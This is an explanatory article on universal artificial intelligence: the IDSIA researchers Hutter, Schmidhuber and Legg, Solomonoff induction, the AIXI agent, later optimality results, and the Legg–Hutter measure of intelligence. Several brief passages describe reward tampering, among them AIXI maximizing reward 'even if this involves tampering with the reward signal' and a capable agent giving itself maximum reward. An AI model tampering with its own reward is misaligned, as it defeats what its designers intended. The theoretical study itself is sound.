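# The universal AI theorists of Lugano and Canberra on superintelligence and its dangers

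## The people, the places and the concepts

Universal artificial intelligence is the mathematical study of the most capable agent that could exist if computing power had no limit. Marcus Hutter, a physicist by training, founded the field around 2000 and did much of his early work on it at the Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence (IDSIA), near Lugano, Switzerland. Jürgen Schmidhuber, the institute's scientific director, worked there on related theory, including a design for a program that rewrites itself. Shane Legg wrote his doctoral thesis there under Hutter and co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010. The three use much of the same mathematics but disagree about its implications for people. Legg has long treated superintelligent machines as a serious danger, Schmidhuber has argued against fearing them, and Hutter has asked what an intelligence explosion could consist of.

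Angelo Dalle Molle, an Italian philanthropist, founded IDSIA in 1988 because he wanted research free of university bureaucracy, according to SUPSI, the university of applied sciences. The institute has had ties with SUPSI and Lugano's own university, the Università della Svizzera italiana (USI), since 2000. Mauro Martinoni, a former official for university affairs, recalled visiting in 1993, when the idea was to close the institute, and said that two of the researchers he met gave him some hope for it (USI, 2023). Schmidhuber, who had a Munich doctorate in neural networks, became scientific director in March 1995, according to KAUST, the Saudi university he joined in 2021.

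Hutter's interests were wider than computing. Hutter, in *HomePage of Marcus Hutter*, names two fundamental problems that he thinks have a chance of solution in his lifetime: artificial intelligence, and the physicists' search for a theory of everything. His path and Legg's crossed in Lugano and then again in London:

- April 2000: Hutter, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, introduced the agent now called AIXI. The paper carries a Munich street address, so the model seems to predate his time at IDSIA. Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, his doctoral thesis, puts the idea in the late 1990s.
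- 2003: Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, an IDSIA report, described a program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful.
- By June 2008: Hutter moved to the Australian National University in Canberra. The title page of Legg's thesis already places him there, although USI's *Talks@IDSIA* (2009), a notice of two guest lectures, still has him "recently moved" a year later.
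- 17 June 2008: Legg defended his thesis, at half past ten in the morning according to USI's *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), the notice of the defence, and the university accepted it that day. Schmidhuber sat on the committee with Hutter.
- 2010: Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind, as TIME reported.
- 2019: Hutter joined DeepMind in London. TIME credits Legg with recruiting his old supervisor.

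### Agent, environment and reward

Hutter's theory describes every task as an exchange between two programs, an agent and an environment. The agent takes actions, and after each one the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. The agent aims to maximize its total reward.

Legg illustrates this with a guessing game. In each round the environment tosses two 50-cent coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads. A right guess wins both coins. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the winnings, a dollar or nothing, are the reward. With fair coins, "one" wins half the time and either other guess wins a quarter of the time, so the agent should always guess one. If each coin lands heads more than two times in three, "two" becomes the best guess, and an agent that does not know the bias has to learn it from the tosses as it plays. Legg argues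 that the same framework fits playing chess, landing an aeroplane and even writing a prize-winning novel.

"As large as possible" also depends on how early rewards are weighed against later ones. Suppose one agent earns 0.5 in every round, while another explores for ninety rounds, earning 0.1 on average, and then earns 1 in every round after that. After 100 rounds the steady agent leads by 50 to 19; after 1,000 rounds the explorer leads by 919 to 500. Theorists settle such cases with a discount factor, a number below one that multiplies each reward once for every round of delay. Here the explorer comes out ahead only if the factor exceeds about 0.991. The designer therefore sets the agent's patience, as well as the source of its reward, and nothing in the definition guarantees that the reward tracks what the designer wanted.

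### Computability and Kolmogorov complexity

A sequence is computable if some program could produce it, given enough time and memory. The digits of π are computable because a finite program can go on printing them for ever. But there are well-defined questions that no program can answer. The best known is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop. No program can answer this correctly for every program. Suppose a program searches the whole numbers for one with a certain property, and stops when it finds one. While it is still running, it may be about to stop or it may run for ever, and watching it can never show that it will run for ever.

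Kolmogorov complexity measures how simple a thing is by the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a thousand zeros is simple because one short line of code prints it. A record of a thousand coin flips, written as zeros and ones, almost certainly needs a program about a thousand bits long, because the program has to contain more or less the whole string. There are 2^1000 strings of that length and fewer than 2^990 programs shorter than 990 bits, so fewer than one string in 1,024 has a program that saves more than ten bits. The first million binary digits of π look like coin flips, but a program of modest length computes them all.

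Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language, although switching languages changes the figure by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. That constant hardly matters for long strings but can outweigh everything else for short ones. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, because confirming that a program is the shortest means ruling out every shorter one, and some of those will still be running however long one waits. A search can only lower its estimate, so researchers who need a figure often use the size of a compressed file.

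### The universal prior and Solomonoff induction

Most people would continue the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7 with 9, but the formula 2n − 1 + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4) yields 1, 3, 5, 7 and then 33. Legg uses this example to introduce two old principles of reasoning. Epicurus advised keeping every hypothesis that fits the evidence, and William of Ockham preferred the simplest. The eighteenth-century mathematician Thomas Bayes supplied the arithmetic that combines them. Each hypothesis starts with a probability, called its prior, which rises or falls according to how well the hypothesis predicted what happened.

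For example, a coin may be fair, two-headed or two-tailed, and each possibility starts with a probability of one third. Four heads in a row rule out the two-tailed coin, raise the probability of the two-headed coin to 16/17, and lower that of the fair coin to 1/17. Averaging the remaining hypotheses' predictions, weighted by these probabilities, gives a probability of 33/34 that the next toss is heads.

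The problem is that the starting third depends on how someone happened to draw up the list of possibilities. If the list had been only "biased" and "fair", equal shares would have given the fair coin a half. With infinitely many hypotheses, equal shares are impossible. In the 1960s the American researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed a solution, which others, notably Leonid Levin, developed further. The hypotheses are all the processes that a computer could simulate, and each gets a weight of 2^(−K), where K is its Kolmogorov complexity. This weighting is called the universal prior. Every extra bit of description halves the weight. If the formula that leads to 33 needs twenty more bits than the odd numbers do, it starts with about a millionth of their weight, which is still more than zero. If 33 then turns up, it rules out the odd numbers but not the formula.

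Solomonoff induction is prediction with this prior, updated by Bayes's rule on everything observed so far. In 1978 Solomonoff proved that the expected squared errors of its predictions, measured against the true probabilities, add up to at most (ln 2 / 2) × K over an endless sequence, where K is the complexity of the true process. For a process that takes 100 bits to describe, the total is below 35. The proof uses the fact that the true process is one of the hypotheses in the mixture, with a weight of 2^(−K), so the mixture always gives the observed events at least 2^(−K) times the probability that the true process gives them.

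The theorem assumes that the true process is computable. Legg considers this hardly a restriction, since in his view essentially all well-defined hypotheses are computable.

No computer can run Solomonoff induction, however. Its weights require Kolmogorov complexities, which cannot be computed because of the halting problem. A program can approximate the prior from below but cannot determine how close its approximation is. The uncomputability of Solomonoff induction can also be shown more directly. For any predictor that a computer can run, there is a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of the one predicted. A computer can produce this sequence by running the predictor and flipping each prediction. The predictor gets every bit wrong, but Solomonoff induction eventually predicts every computable sequence well, so no computer can run it. AIXI plans with the same prior and is also uncomputable,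 which Hutter called the model's major drawback in the abstract of his first paper.

### Superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

Superintelligence here means a machine that far exceeds human intellectual ability across most tasks. It goes beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do the range of cognitive tasks people can. Older definitions of superintelligence usually compare the machine with a single person, but some recent ones are more demanding. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose fourteen authors include Hutter and Legg, describes superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of humans.

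The older comparison goes back at least to the British mathematician I. J. Good, whom Legg quotes at length. In 1965 Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

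Most of the later dispute over Good's argument concerns a premise he left unstated, that improvements do not become harder to find faster than the machines become better at finding them. Genewein and colleagues explain that if the growth rate rises with the level reached, growth in theory goes to infinity in finite time. They credit Solomonoff with first discussing that possibility for self-improving AI, in 1985. Real systems usually run into friction long before then, and their growth levels off in an S-curve. They write that nobody yet knows where friction would set in for machines that do AI research. Legg's 2008 version relied less on self-design. He expected people to build a much larger machine soon after anyone had credibly demonstrated general intelligence in one.

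### The standing of the subject in the 2000s

Legg wrote that superintelligent machines were an "almost taboo" topic among researchers at the time, and that they assured the public that the cleverest computer in the world was perhaps as smart as an ant. He traced this attitude to old embarrassments. Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, had predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do. Disappointment followed, then funding cuts, and parts of the field eventually stopped using the name "artificial intelligence".

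Hutter (2012) gave a similar account four years later in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote that most AI researchers avoided discussing intelligence because the subject was old, difficult and politically charged, and because they didn't need to discuss it to build a system for one narrow job. Many also believed that general intelligence had no mathematical definition. Hutter thought that slow progress and philosophical doubts had together reduced interest in funding work on the foundations of AGI.

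Both men were describing the neglect of their own specialty and may have exaggerated it. The record is milder than the word "taboo" suggests. *New Scientist* covered the work in 2005, and Legg's thesis won a prize. Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, spoke at a 2007 conference held by the Singularity Institute, an American charity devoted to AI safety. Funding was harder to get. Legg's acknowledgements thanked the Swiss National Science Foundation for supporting the research with two grants, and added that many funding agencies would not support such "blue-sky research".

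## AIXI, Hutter's model of an optimal agent

Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence that would go on the same way whatever the predictor did. An agent's actions change what happens next. Hutter therefore extended the universal prior from programs that print sequences to programs that respond to actions, and added a planner that picks the action with the highest expected total reward. The result is AIXI. In his 2012 overview Hutter fits the whole model on one line:

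aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q: U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The round brackets after each max and Σ show what it ranges over. The current cycle is k, and m is the last cycle of the agent's life. In each cycle, a is the action, o the observation and r the reward; an observation and its reward together make up a percept. Each q is a program that might be the environment, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. U is a universal machine, a computer that can run any program, so choosing U amounts to choosing the programming language.

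The equation is easiest to read from the right-hand end. The last sum takes one complete history of the agent's actions and percepts, from the first cycle to the last. It adds up the weights of all the programs that would produce exactly those percepts in response to those actions, and the weights again halve with every extra bit of program length. The past is fixed, so a program that would have produced different past percepts contributes nothing. AIXI needs no learning mechanism beyond eliminating the programs that its experience contradicts.

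The square bracket adds up the rewards from the present cycle to the last. To its left, max and Σ alternate, with a max for each choice by the agent and a Σ for each response from the environment. The calculation runs backwards from the end of the agent's life. At cycle m only one decision remains, so for each possible history the best action is the one with the highest average reward. The resulting values are used to find the best actions at cycle m − 1 in the same way, and so on back to the present. Chess programs search in much the same way, but use the opponent's best reply instead of an average.

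AIXI has no model of itself as part of the world, and it maximizes expected reward regardless of how that reward is produced, even if this involves tampering with the reward signal.

### A case with two environments

Suppose that only two environments are possible. A takes 3 bits to describe and B takes 5, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. Dividing each weight by the total gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The agent has two buttons. The left one gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B, and the right one does the reverse. The expected reward is 0.8 for left and 0.2 for right, so AIXI presses left.

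Now suppose that a light comes on before the agent has pressed anything, and that A gave this a probability of 0.1 and B 0.9. Multiplying each program's weight by its probability gives 0.08 for A and 0.18 for B. Dividing these by their total, 0.26, gives new weights of about 0.31 and 0.69. The observation favoured B by nine to one, which outweighed the fourfold advantage A had for being shorter. The right button now has the higher expected reward, so AIXI switches to it.

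Hutter's equation uses deterministic programs, each of which either turns on the light or does not. An environment that turns on the light with probability 0.1 corresponds to a set of such programs, a tenth of which, by weight, turn it on. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) gives an equivalent form of the equation that weights probabilistic environments directly, by 2^(−K).

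The same example shows how AIXI decides whether to explore. Suppose the agent can press a button once, and can first give up some reward to look at the light. Without looking, it presses left and expects 0.8. If it looks, there is a 0.26 chance that the light is on, in which case it presses right and expects 0.69. There is a 0.74 chance that the light is off, which raises the probability of A to 0.97, and then it presses left. The average is 0.26 × 0.69 + 0.74 × 0.97, or 0.9. Looking therefore adds 0.1 to the expected reward, so AIXI looks if it has to give up less than that. The equation contains no separate instruction to be curious. Information has value only through the better choices it leads to, and how much value it has depends on the agent's initial weights.

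### What Hutter proved

In the abstract of his first paper, Hutter claimed to have strong arguments that AIXI is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". He also admitted that he had difficulty proving in what sense it was optimal, and much of the later theory is an attempt to find a suitable sense.

Solomonoff's guarantee about prediction carries over to AIXI with a limit twice as high, K × ln 2, where K is now the complexity of the true environment. But the guarantee covers only the percepts that follow the actions AIXI takes, so its expectations about actions it never tries may stay wrong for ever.

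Hutter also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) presented this as a necessary condition for an optimal agent. A stronger version, balanced Pareto optimality, compares agents' average performance over all environments, weighted by the prior. No agent has a higher average than AIXI, because AIXI is defined to maximize it.

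No agent, AIXI included, can eventually do as well in every environment as an agent that knew the environment from the start. Hutter shows this with two environments in which the first action decides everything. In one, action 1 leads to heaven, a reward of 1 in every cycle, and action 0 leads to hell, a reward of 0 in every cycle. In the other, the two actions are swapped. Whichever action an agent takes first, it ends up in hell in one of the two environments.

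His convergence theorem therefore applies only to some classes of environments. There must be a single policy (a rule that gives an action for every history) whose long-run average reward approaches the best possible in every environment of the class. If there is, a Bayesian agent whose prior covers exactly that class will also approach the best possible average reward in each environment. Slot machines with unknown odds meet the condition, as do repeated games and many environments in which every mistake is recoverable. The class of all computable environments fails it because it includes the heaven and hell environments. So the theorem covers variants of AIXI with narrower priors, one for each class, but not AIXI with its full universal prior.

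Hutter found it hard even to bound the number of mistakes. Suppose exactly one output earns a reward, like a password, and it takes 20 bits to describe. In the worst case, an agent can do no better than try about a million candidates one by one. A predictor of a sequence with a 20-bit description makes at most a fixed multiple of 20 errors, because each error removes half of the remaining programs by weight, while a wrong password may rule out only one candidate.

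An infinite lifetime can also cause the agent trouble. In one example, s days of work in a row earn s² days of paid holiday, and only the holiday brings a reward. An agent that lives for 110 days does best to work for 10 days and then rest for 100. An agent that lives for ever always does better by working one more day first, so it never takes the holiday and gets no reward. Hutter pointed out that this happens even to an agent that knows the rules of its environment perfectly. He suspected that an infinite lifetime was harmless in less peculiar environments, but he had no proof.

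Hutter also had no proof of the claim that mattered most to him. In 2003 he asserted that AIXI can learn every problem "of relevance", meaning that its share of wrong decisions tends to zero, and he thought a proof might be feasible. In 2012 he still thought AIXI was probably optimal in stronger senses than those he had established.

### Versions that a computer can run

AIXI is uncomputable for the same reason as Solomonoff induction, although Hutter called it "limit-computable". A program could keep revising its choice of action as it ran more candidates for longer, and barring an exact tie it would settle on the right one, but no one could ever tell that it had settled. Even with all the weights given, the planning would take too much computation. With ten actions and ten percepts, looking ten cycles ahead means following 10^20 branches.

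Hutter's first answer was AIXItl, which limits the programs it considers to l bits in length and t steps of running time per cycle. He assumed that some program within those limits would act intelligently enough, an assumption he called the very basis of AI. An agent could then run all programs up to that length for t steps each and adopt the best suggestion. He compared this to monkeys at typewriters, one of whom eventually produces Shakespeare.

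The best suggestion is hard to recognize because a program can attach any estimate of reward to the action it proposes, and the agent does not know the environment well enough to check the estimate. AIXItl chooses the suggestion with the highest provable lower bound on its expected reward. This requires building a formal logic into the agent and defining the universal machine in that logic. Hutter proved that AIXItl is superior to any other agent with the same limits on time and length, under an ordering he defined for the purpose.

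AIXItl takes on the order of t × 2^l steps per cycle. For programs of 100 bits, about the length of twelve typed characters, 2^l is already about 10^30. In 2012 Hutter described AIXItl as intractable.

Veness and colleagues made a more practical version of AIXI by replacing each half with a method that needs less computation. For learning, they replaced the set of all programs with prediction suffix trees, which predict the next bit from the most recent bits, up to a fixed limit. A data compression technique called context tree weighting averages over an enormous number of these trees and gives the simpler ones more weight. The time needed to process a new percept doesn't grow with the length of the history. For planning, the program samples imagined futures from this model, draws more samples from the promising branches, and averages the results. Go-playing programs had recently done well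 with the same kind of search.

The agent started without the rules of any game, and received only strings of bits for observations and rewards. In the first phase it built its model, often taking random actions. The researchers then switched off the random actions and recorded its average reward over 5,000 cycles. On eight small problems it came close to the best possible play:

| Problem | What it involves | Cycles of experience | Search time per cycle | Average reward |
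|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | Find the right cell of four, with identical observations everywhere | 5,000 | 0.1 s | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | Find the cheese while sensing only the adjacent walls | 2,500 | 0.5 s | 1.28 |
| Tiger | Open the door with gold (+10) and avoid the tiger (−100); listening costs 1 and is right 85% of the time | 25,000 | 10.6 s | 1.12 |
| Extended tiger | The same, but the agent has to listen sitting down and stand up to open a door; gold pays 30 | 50,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 |
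| 4 × 4 grid | Reach one corner without any informative observations | 25,000 | 0.3 s | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | Beat an opponent who moves at random | 500,000 | 4.1 s | 0.60 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | Exploit an opponent who repeats rock after winning with it | 10,000 | 2.5 s | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker | Three-card poker against an opponent with an equilibrium strategy | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s | 0.06 |

The figure for poker matches the theoretical maximum of 1/18 per round. Veness and colleagues also ran two rival learning programs, U-Tree and Active-LZ, and their own agent equalled or beat both in every comparison they made. They wrote the U-Tree program themselves because there was no public version, but they tuned it separately for each problem.

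The ninth problem was a version of Pac-Man with about 10^60 possible states. The agent could see only the walls beside it and any ghosts or food in a straight line of sight, and it could smell food a few steps away. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, which makes them edible. The optimal score is unknown.

These results show that averaging over simple models and planning ahead can work without knowledge of the domain, and Hutter thought they finally answered the critics who saw universal AI as only a theory. But most of the problems were tiny, and on all but two of them a much cruder planner did about as well as the sampling one, which suggests that they tested planning only lightly. Veness and colleagues acknowledged that the agent could not be expected to cope with real images or sound. They also had to add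 the random exploration by hand, because the exploration that AIXI's equation prescribes required too much computation, so the experiments did not show whether AIXI's own way of exploring works well.

### Priors that stop AIXI from exploring

Laurent Orseau showed in 2010 that AIXI does not achieve asymptotic optimality in all computable environments, contrary to what Hutter had expected. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Hutter and his doctoral student Jan Leike traced the problem to the choice of the universal machine U. In Solomonoff induction this choice hardly matters, because changing the machine changes the number of errors by at most a constant, but Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI has no such guarantee.

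Their main construction is the "dogmatic prior". It starts with any computable policy, such as "always press left", and an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary universal mixture as long as the agent follows that policy. An agent that departs from the policy goes to hell, where its reward is 0 forever. The dogmatic prior gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2, for some small ε. Every computable environment still has a positive weight, so the new prior is as universal as the old one.

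With ε at 0.01, the agent gives the punishing environment a probability of about 99% and the old mixture about 1%. The value of a course of action runs from 0, for no reward ever, to 1, for the highest reward in every cycle. Pressing right is worth at most 0.0099, because it is worth nothing in the punishing environment. Pressing left is worth whatever the old mixture expects of it, say 0.3, so the agent presses left. The outcome gives it no evidence about the threat, since both environments predict the same percepts as long as the agent presses left, and the odds stay at 99 to 1. Even if the right button gave the highest reward every time, AIXI would never find out. It breaks away only if the expected value of pressing left falls to around ε.

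With ε at 0.01, programs for the ordinary machine need to be only seven bits longer on the rigged one. The rigged machine is also easy to describe if the dogma is simple. Leike and Hutter apply the idea to predicting bits. A policy that gets every third bit right earns a third of the maximum reward, and a suitable prior makes AIXI follow it, so AIXI does worse than it would by flipping a coin. AIXI avoids this only if it is extremely short-sighted. If it cares only about the next reward, it does succeed at prediction, because threats about the future don't affect its choices.

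A second construction, the "indifference prior", applies to agents with a finite lifetime of m cycles. If there are two possible actions, 0 and 1, each program on the rigged machine begins with m extra bits, which the machine uses to flip or keep each of the agent's first m actions before the environment receives them. All combinations of extra bits carry equal weight, so the environment receives the same mixture of actions whatever the agent does. AIXI therefore values every policy equally, and its behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. Leike and Hutter regard this machine as unnatural because all its programs are longer than m bits. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds a "Gödel prior" that prevents AIXItl from taking any action.

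Leike and Hutter also proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. Suppose a rival does at least as well as a given policy in every environment and better in some. The two must choose different actions after some history. Some environment reproduces that history, then gives the original policy maximum reward forever and the rival none. This environment is computable even if the policy is not, because its program needs to contain only one finite history and one action. The rival does worse there, which contradicts the assumption. By this argument, even an agent that does nothing is Pareto optimal. Hutter's theorem that AIXI is Pareto optimal remains true, but it gives no reason to prefer AIXI to any other policy.

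The paper goes through the other proposed meanings of "optimal" as well:

| Sense of "optimal" | What it demands | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal in the true environment | The highest expected reward in the actual environment | The agent would have to know the environment in advance |
| Pareto | No rival is as good everywhere and better somewhere | Every policy qualifies |
| Balanced Pareto | The highest prior-weighted average over all environments | AIXI qualifies, but only by the standard of its own universal machine |
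| Self-optimizing | The best long-run average reward in every environment | No policy qualifies across all computable environments |
| Strong asymptotic | Expected reward converges to the optimum | No agent can achieve it |
| Weak asymptotic | Expected reward converges to the optimum on average over time | AIXI fails; a modified agent succeeds |

The balanced Pareto result also undermines the Legg–Hutter measure, which ranks agents by the same weighted average. Leike and Hutter concluded that every remaining optimality result for AIXI is either trivial or depends on a subjective choice. They called AIXI a relative theory but allowed that it may still serve as a "gold standard" for AI.

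### Defences and repairs

Hutter had already offered a defence in 2003, when he suggested regarding AIXI as optimal by construction. Statisticians do this with simpler problems. For slot machines with unknown odds, they assume a prior over the odds and work out the play with the highest expected winnings, and they widely accept the answer as optimal even though it depends on the prior. By this standard the dogmatic AIXI also acts optimally, because it does the best it can with the terrible beliefs it was given. This defence is enough if AIXI is meant only as a coherent account of rational choice from given beliefs, but it was also supposed to be an agent that needs no particular beliefs to succeed.

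That would require a universal machine that everyone could accept as natural. Markus Müller made the most serious attempt to find one in 2010. He let universal machines simulate one another, with probabilities that depended on the length of the translating program each simulation needed, and looked for a distribution over the machines that this process would leave unchanged, but no such distribution exists. A more modest rule would accept only machines that translate to and from some reference machine with short programs. Leike and Hutter object that this moves the arbitrary choice to the reference machine.

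Adding exploration has worked better. According to Leike and Hutter, the underlying fault is that an agent that discounts the future has to start exploiting what it knows almost at once, when it knows little beyond its prior. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp (2013) adds extra exploration to the Bayesian agent, and its expected reward, averaged over time, converges to the optimum whichever universal machine is used. Another remedy is Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one environment at random according to its current probabilities and acts for a while as if that were the true one. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) cites this method as a way to ease AIXI's failure to converge.

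These repairs create risks for any agent with power over the real world. BayesExp has to take actions that by its own estimate are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Convergence is also a questionable goal, because an agent can satisfy the weak asymptotic criterion by entering a trap with very low rewards and no way out, where the best available policy is easy to find. The thorough explorer learns whether the threat that deters the dogmatic agent is real only by exposing itself to it. Leike and Hutter ended their paper by asking what a good criterion of optimality would be.

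*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI from rewards to any continuous utility function and proves that an optimal policy exists for the extended agent, though this is again optimality relative to a prior. According to the paper, objective guarantees remain difficult to prove because an agent meant for every environment cannot rely on the usual simplifying assumptions, such as that the next percept depends only on the current situation. Genewein and colleagues nevertheless take universal AI as the theoretical endpoint of machine intelligence and describe it as well understood.

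## The Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence

AIXI has the highest average reward over all computable environments when simpler environments are weighted more heavily. The same average can be used to score any other agent. In an early short paper, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter proposed this score as a measure of machine intelligence and noted that it is a variant of an ordering of agents from the theory of AIXI. To justify calling the score "intelligence", they had to connect it with what other people meant by the word.

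### From seventy definitions to one sentence

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter 2007) lists 18 definitions from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional groups, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter 2007), the main paper on the measure, criticizes some of them. Lewis Terman, who adapted the first modern intelligence test for American children, defined intelligence as the ability to think abstractly, which leaves abstract thinking undefined. Another psychologist, V. A. C. Henmon, included "knowledge possessed" in his definition, and by that standard a library might be intelligent. Legg and Hutter thought Edwin Boring's remark that intelligence is whatever intelligence tests measure was less flippant than it sounds, because a general ability is visible only in performance on many different tasks.

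Most other definitions of intelligence describe an individual dealing with an environment, and connect intelligence with success at some goal and with adapting to new circumstances. Legg and Hutter condensed this into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." The definition does not mention learning, reasoning or planning because an agent without these abilities would fail in many environments anyway. A machine could also be intelligent by this definition because of abilities that people lack.

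Legg and Hutter admitted that it is hard to call any definition objectively correct, and claimed only that some are more concise, precise and general than others. The main paper bases its definition on ten others that they thought already took a similar perspective, so those ten agree partly because of how they were selected.

Psychologists also disagreed about how time relates to intelligence. A young child adapts quickly but can do little, and an adult can do much more because of experience. Legg and Hutter reasoned that solving a hard problem at once shows experience, and that solving it after unlimited trial and error may show very little intelligence. They concluded that intelligence is the ability to learn as quickly as the problem allows.

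### The formula

The sentence becomes an equation:

Υ(π) = Σ(μ ∈ E) 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- Υ, the Greek capital upsilon, is the agent's score.
- π is the agent, a rule that gives a probability for each possible next action after any history of observations, rewards and actions. It can be a program, a function that no computer could run, or a person pressing buttons.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward.
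- E is the set of all computable environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, and 2^(−K(μ)) is its weight, as in the universal prior.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, a number from 0 to 1.

V stands for the ability to achieve, and E for the wide range of environments. Goals have no symbol because each environment determines what earns a reward. The limit of 1 on the total reward makes a discount factor unnecessary. With a factor of 0.95, for example, an agent would look only about twenty cycles ahead. Legg and Hutter wanted a single definition that did not depend on such a setting.

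Legg and Hutter added the weight 2^(−K), which has no counterpart in the original sentence, to favour simple environments, because they regarded a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. Their example is a game with twenty $10 notes on a table. A questioner points to each note in turn and asks "Yes or no?" The player gets the note for a yes and loses it for a no. After a dozen rounds any intelligent player says yes every time. But unknown to the player, the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes in the thirteenth round. A less intelligent player who has noticed no pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter wanted the measure to reward the choice most likely to succeed given what the agent knows, even though it sometimes fails.

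An example with three environments shows how the weights work. A specialist earns the maximum reward in environment C and nothing in the other two, while a generalist earns half the maximum in all three.

| Environment | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward | Complexity and weight | Complexity and weight on another machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 2 bits, 1/4 | 6 bits, 1/64 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 4 bits, 1/16 | 4 bits, 1/16 |
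| C | 1 | 0.5 | 6 bits, 1/64 | 2 bits, 1/4 |

The specialist scores 1 × 1/64, or 0.016. The generalist scores 0.5 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64), or 0.164, about ten times as much. The last column uses a different reference machine (the U of AIXI's equation), on which C has a short description and A a long one. Although neither agent has changed, the specialist now scores 0.25 and beats the generalist, which still scores 0.164.

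IBM's chess computer Deep Blue is a specialist of this kind. Its reward at chess is very high, but chess has a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter argued that a very simple learner would score higher. Their example learner keeps a table of the average reward that followed each action after each observation, picks the best action 90% of the time and acts at random otherwise. But one environment rewards the agent only for doing something different from its last action, and the learner can't exploit this unless its table also covers earlier actions.

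Another environment is a playground slide. Resting at the bottom for the first two cycles earns 1/32 and then 1/64. Climbing earns nothing, but sliding down in the next cycle earns 1/4, so the total is more than five times as large. An agent that considers only the next reward rests, while an agent that adds up the next two rewards climbs.

Legg and Hutter did not know where a person would rank. Much of the human brain processes information from the senses, so they thought people might not score much higher than some learning programs. It is usually hard to prove which of two complicated agents scores higher, so the evidence that the formula agrees with common sense comes mainly from simple cases.

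### Objections and replies

Legg and Hutter presented the measure at several conferences. The most common complaint was that an equation obviously could not define intelligence, and one of them chased a critic out of the conference centre and down the street to ask why. The second most common was that everybody already knew it. Legg and Hutter conceded that the equation follows fairly directly once one accepts agents, rewards and a preference for simplicity, but said that nobody had combined these before.

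A more substantial objection is that nobody can compute the score, since Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. Legg and Hutter replied that a definition is different from a test, and compared intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it has no significant regularity, which no finite set of tests can confirm. If they defined randomness by a fixed set of tests, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. This is a good defence of the definition, but a laboratory that wants to measure a real machine still needs a substitute it can compute. Legg and Hutter suggested replacing Kolmogorov complexity with Levin complexity, which counts a program's running time as well as its length. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) replaces the infinite sum with a finite list of tasks, each with a weight and a score from 0 to 1. Someone then has to choose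 the tasks and weights, which the original formula was meant to avoid.

The measure's dependence on the reference machine is a harder objection to answer. Legg and Hutter acknowledged it and suggested allowing only simple machines. They expected, without proof, that switching between such machines would have little effect on the scores of highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter later showed that even AIXI can score close to the minimum if its prior comes from an unsuitable machine.

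The weights also make a small set of simple environments dominate the score. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determine an agent's score, though almost all environments are more complex than that. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) suggests measuring complexity relative to knowledge of the world, so that realistic environments count for more. That would bring the score closer to what people care about but make it less neutral between humans and other agents. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and decisions in many environments, but describes the weighting as "a particular type of Bayesian thinking". An economist or a statistician could accept the link and choose other weights.

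The use of reward comes from experiments with animals, where a researcher cannot explain a task to a rat and has to guide it with food. Legg and Hutter wanted a measure for agents that might not understand language, so they used reward for every agent. They conceded that the physical universe does not provide rewards, and that a person's pleasure and pain arise inside the person. A more accurate model would have a separate goal system that judged the state of the world and rewarded the agent accordingly. An agent that controlled its own rewards could give itself the maximum, which they compared to taking drugs. They left the goal system inside the environment for convenience. The measure therefore assumes that an agent cannot control its own reward, but a capable machine in the real world might be able to.

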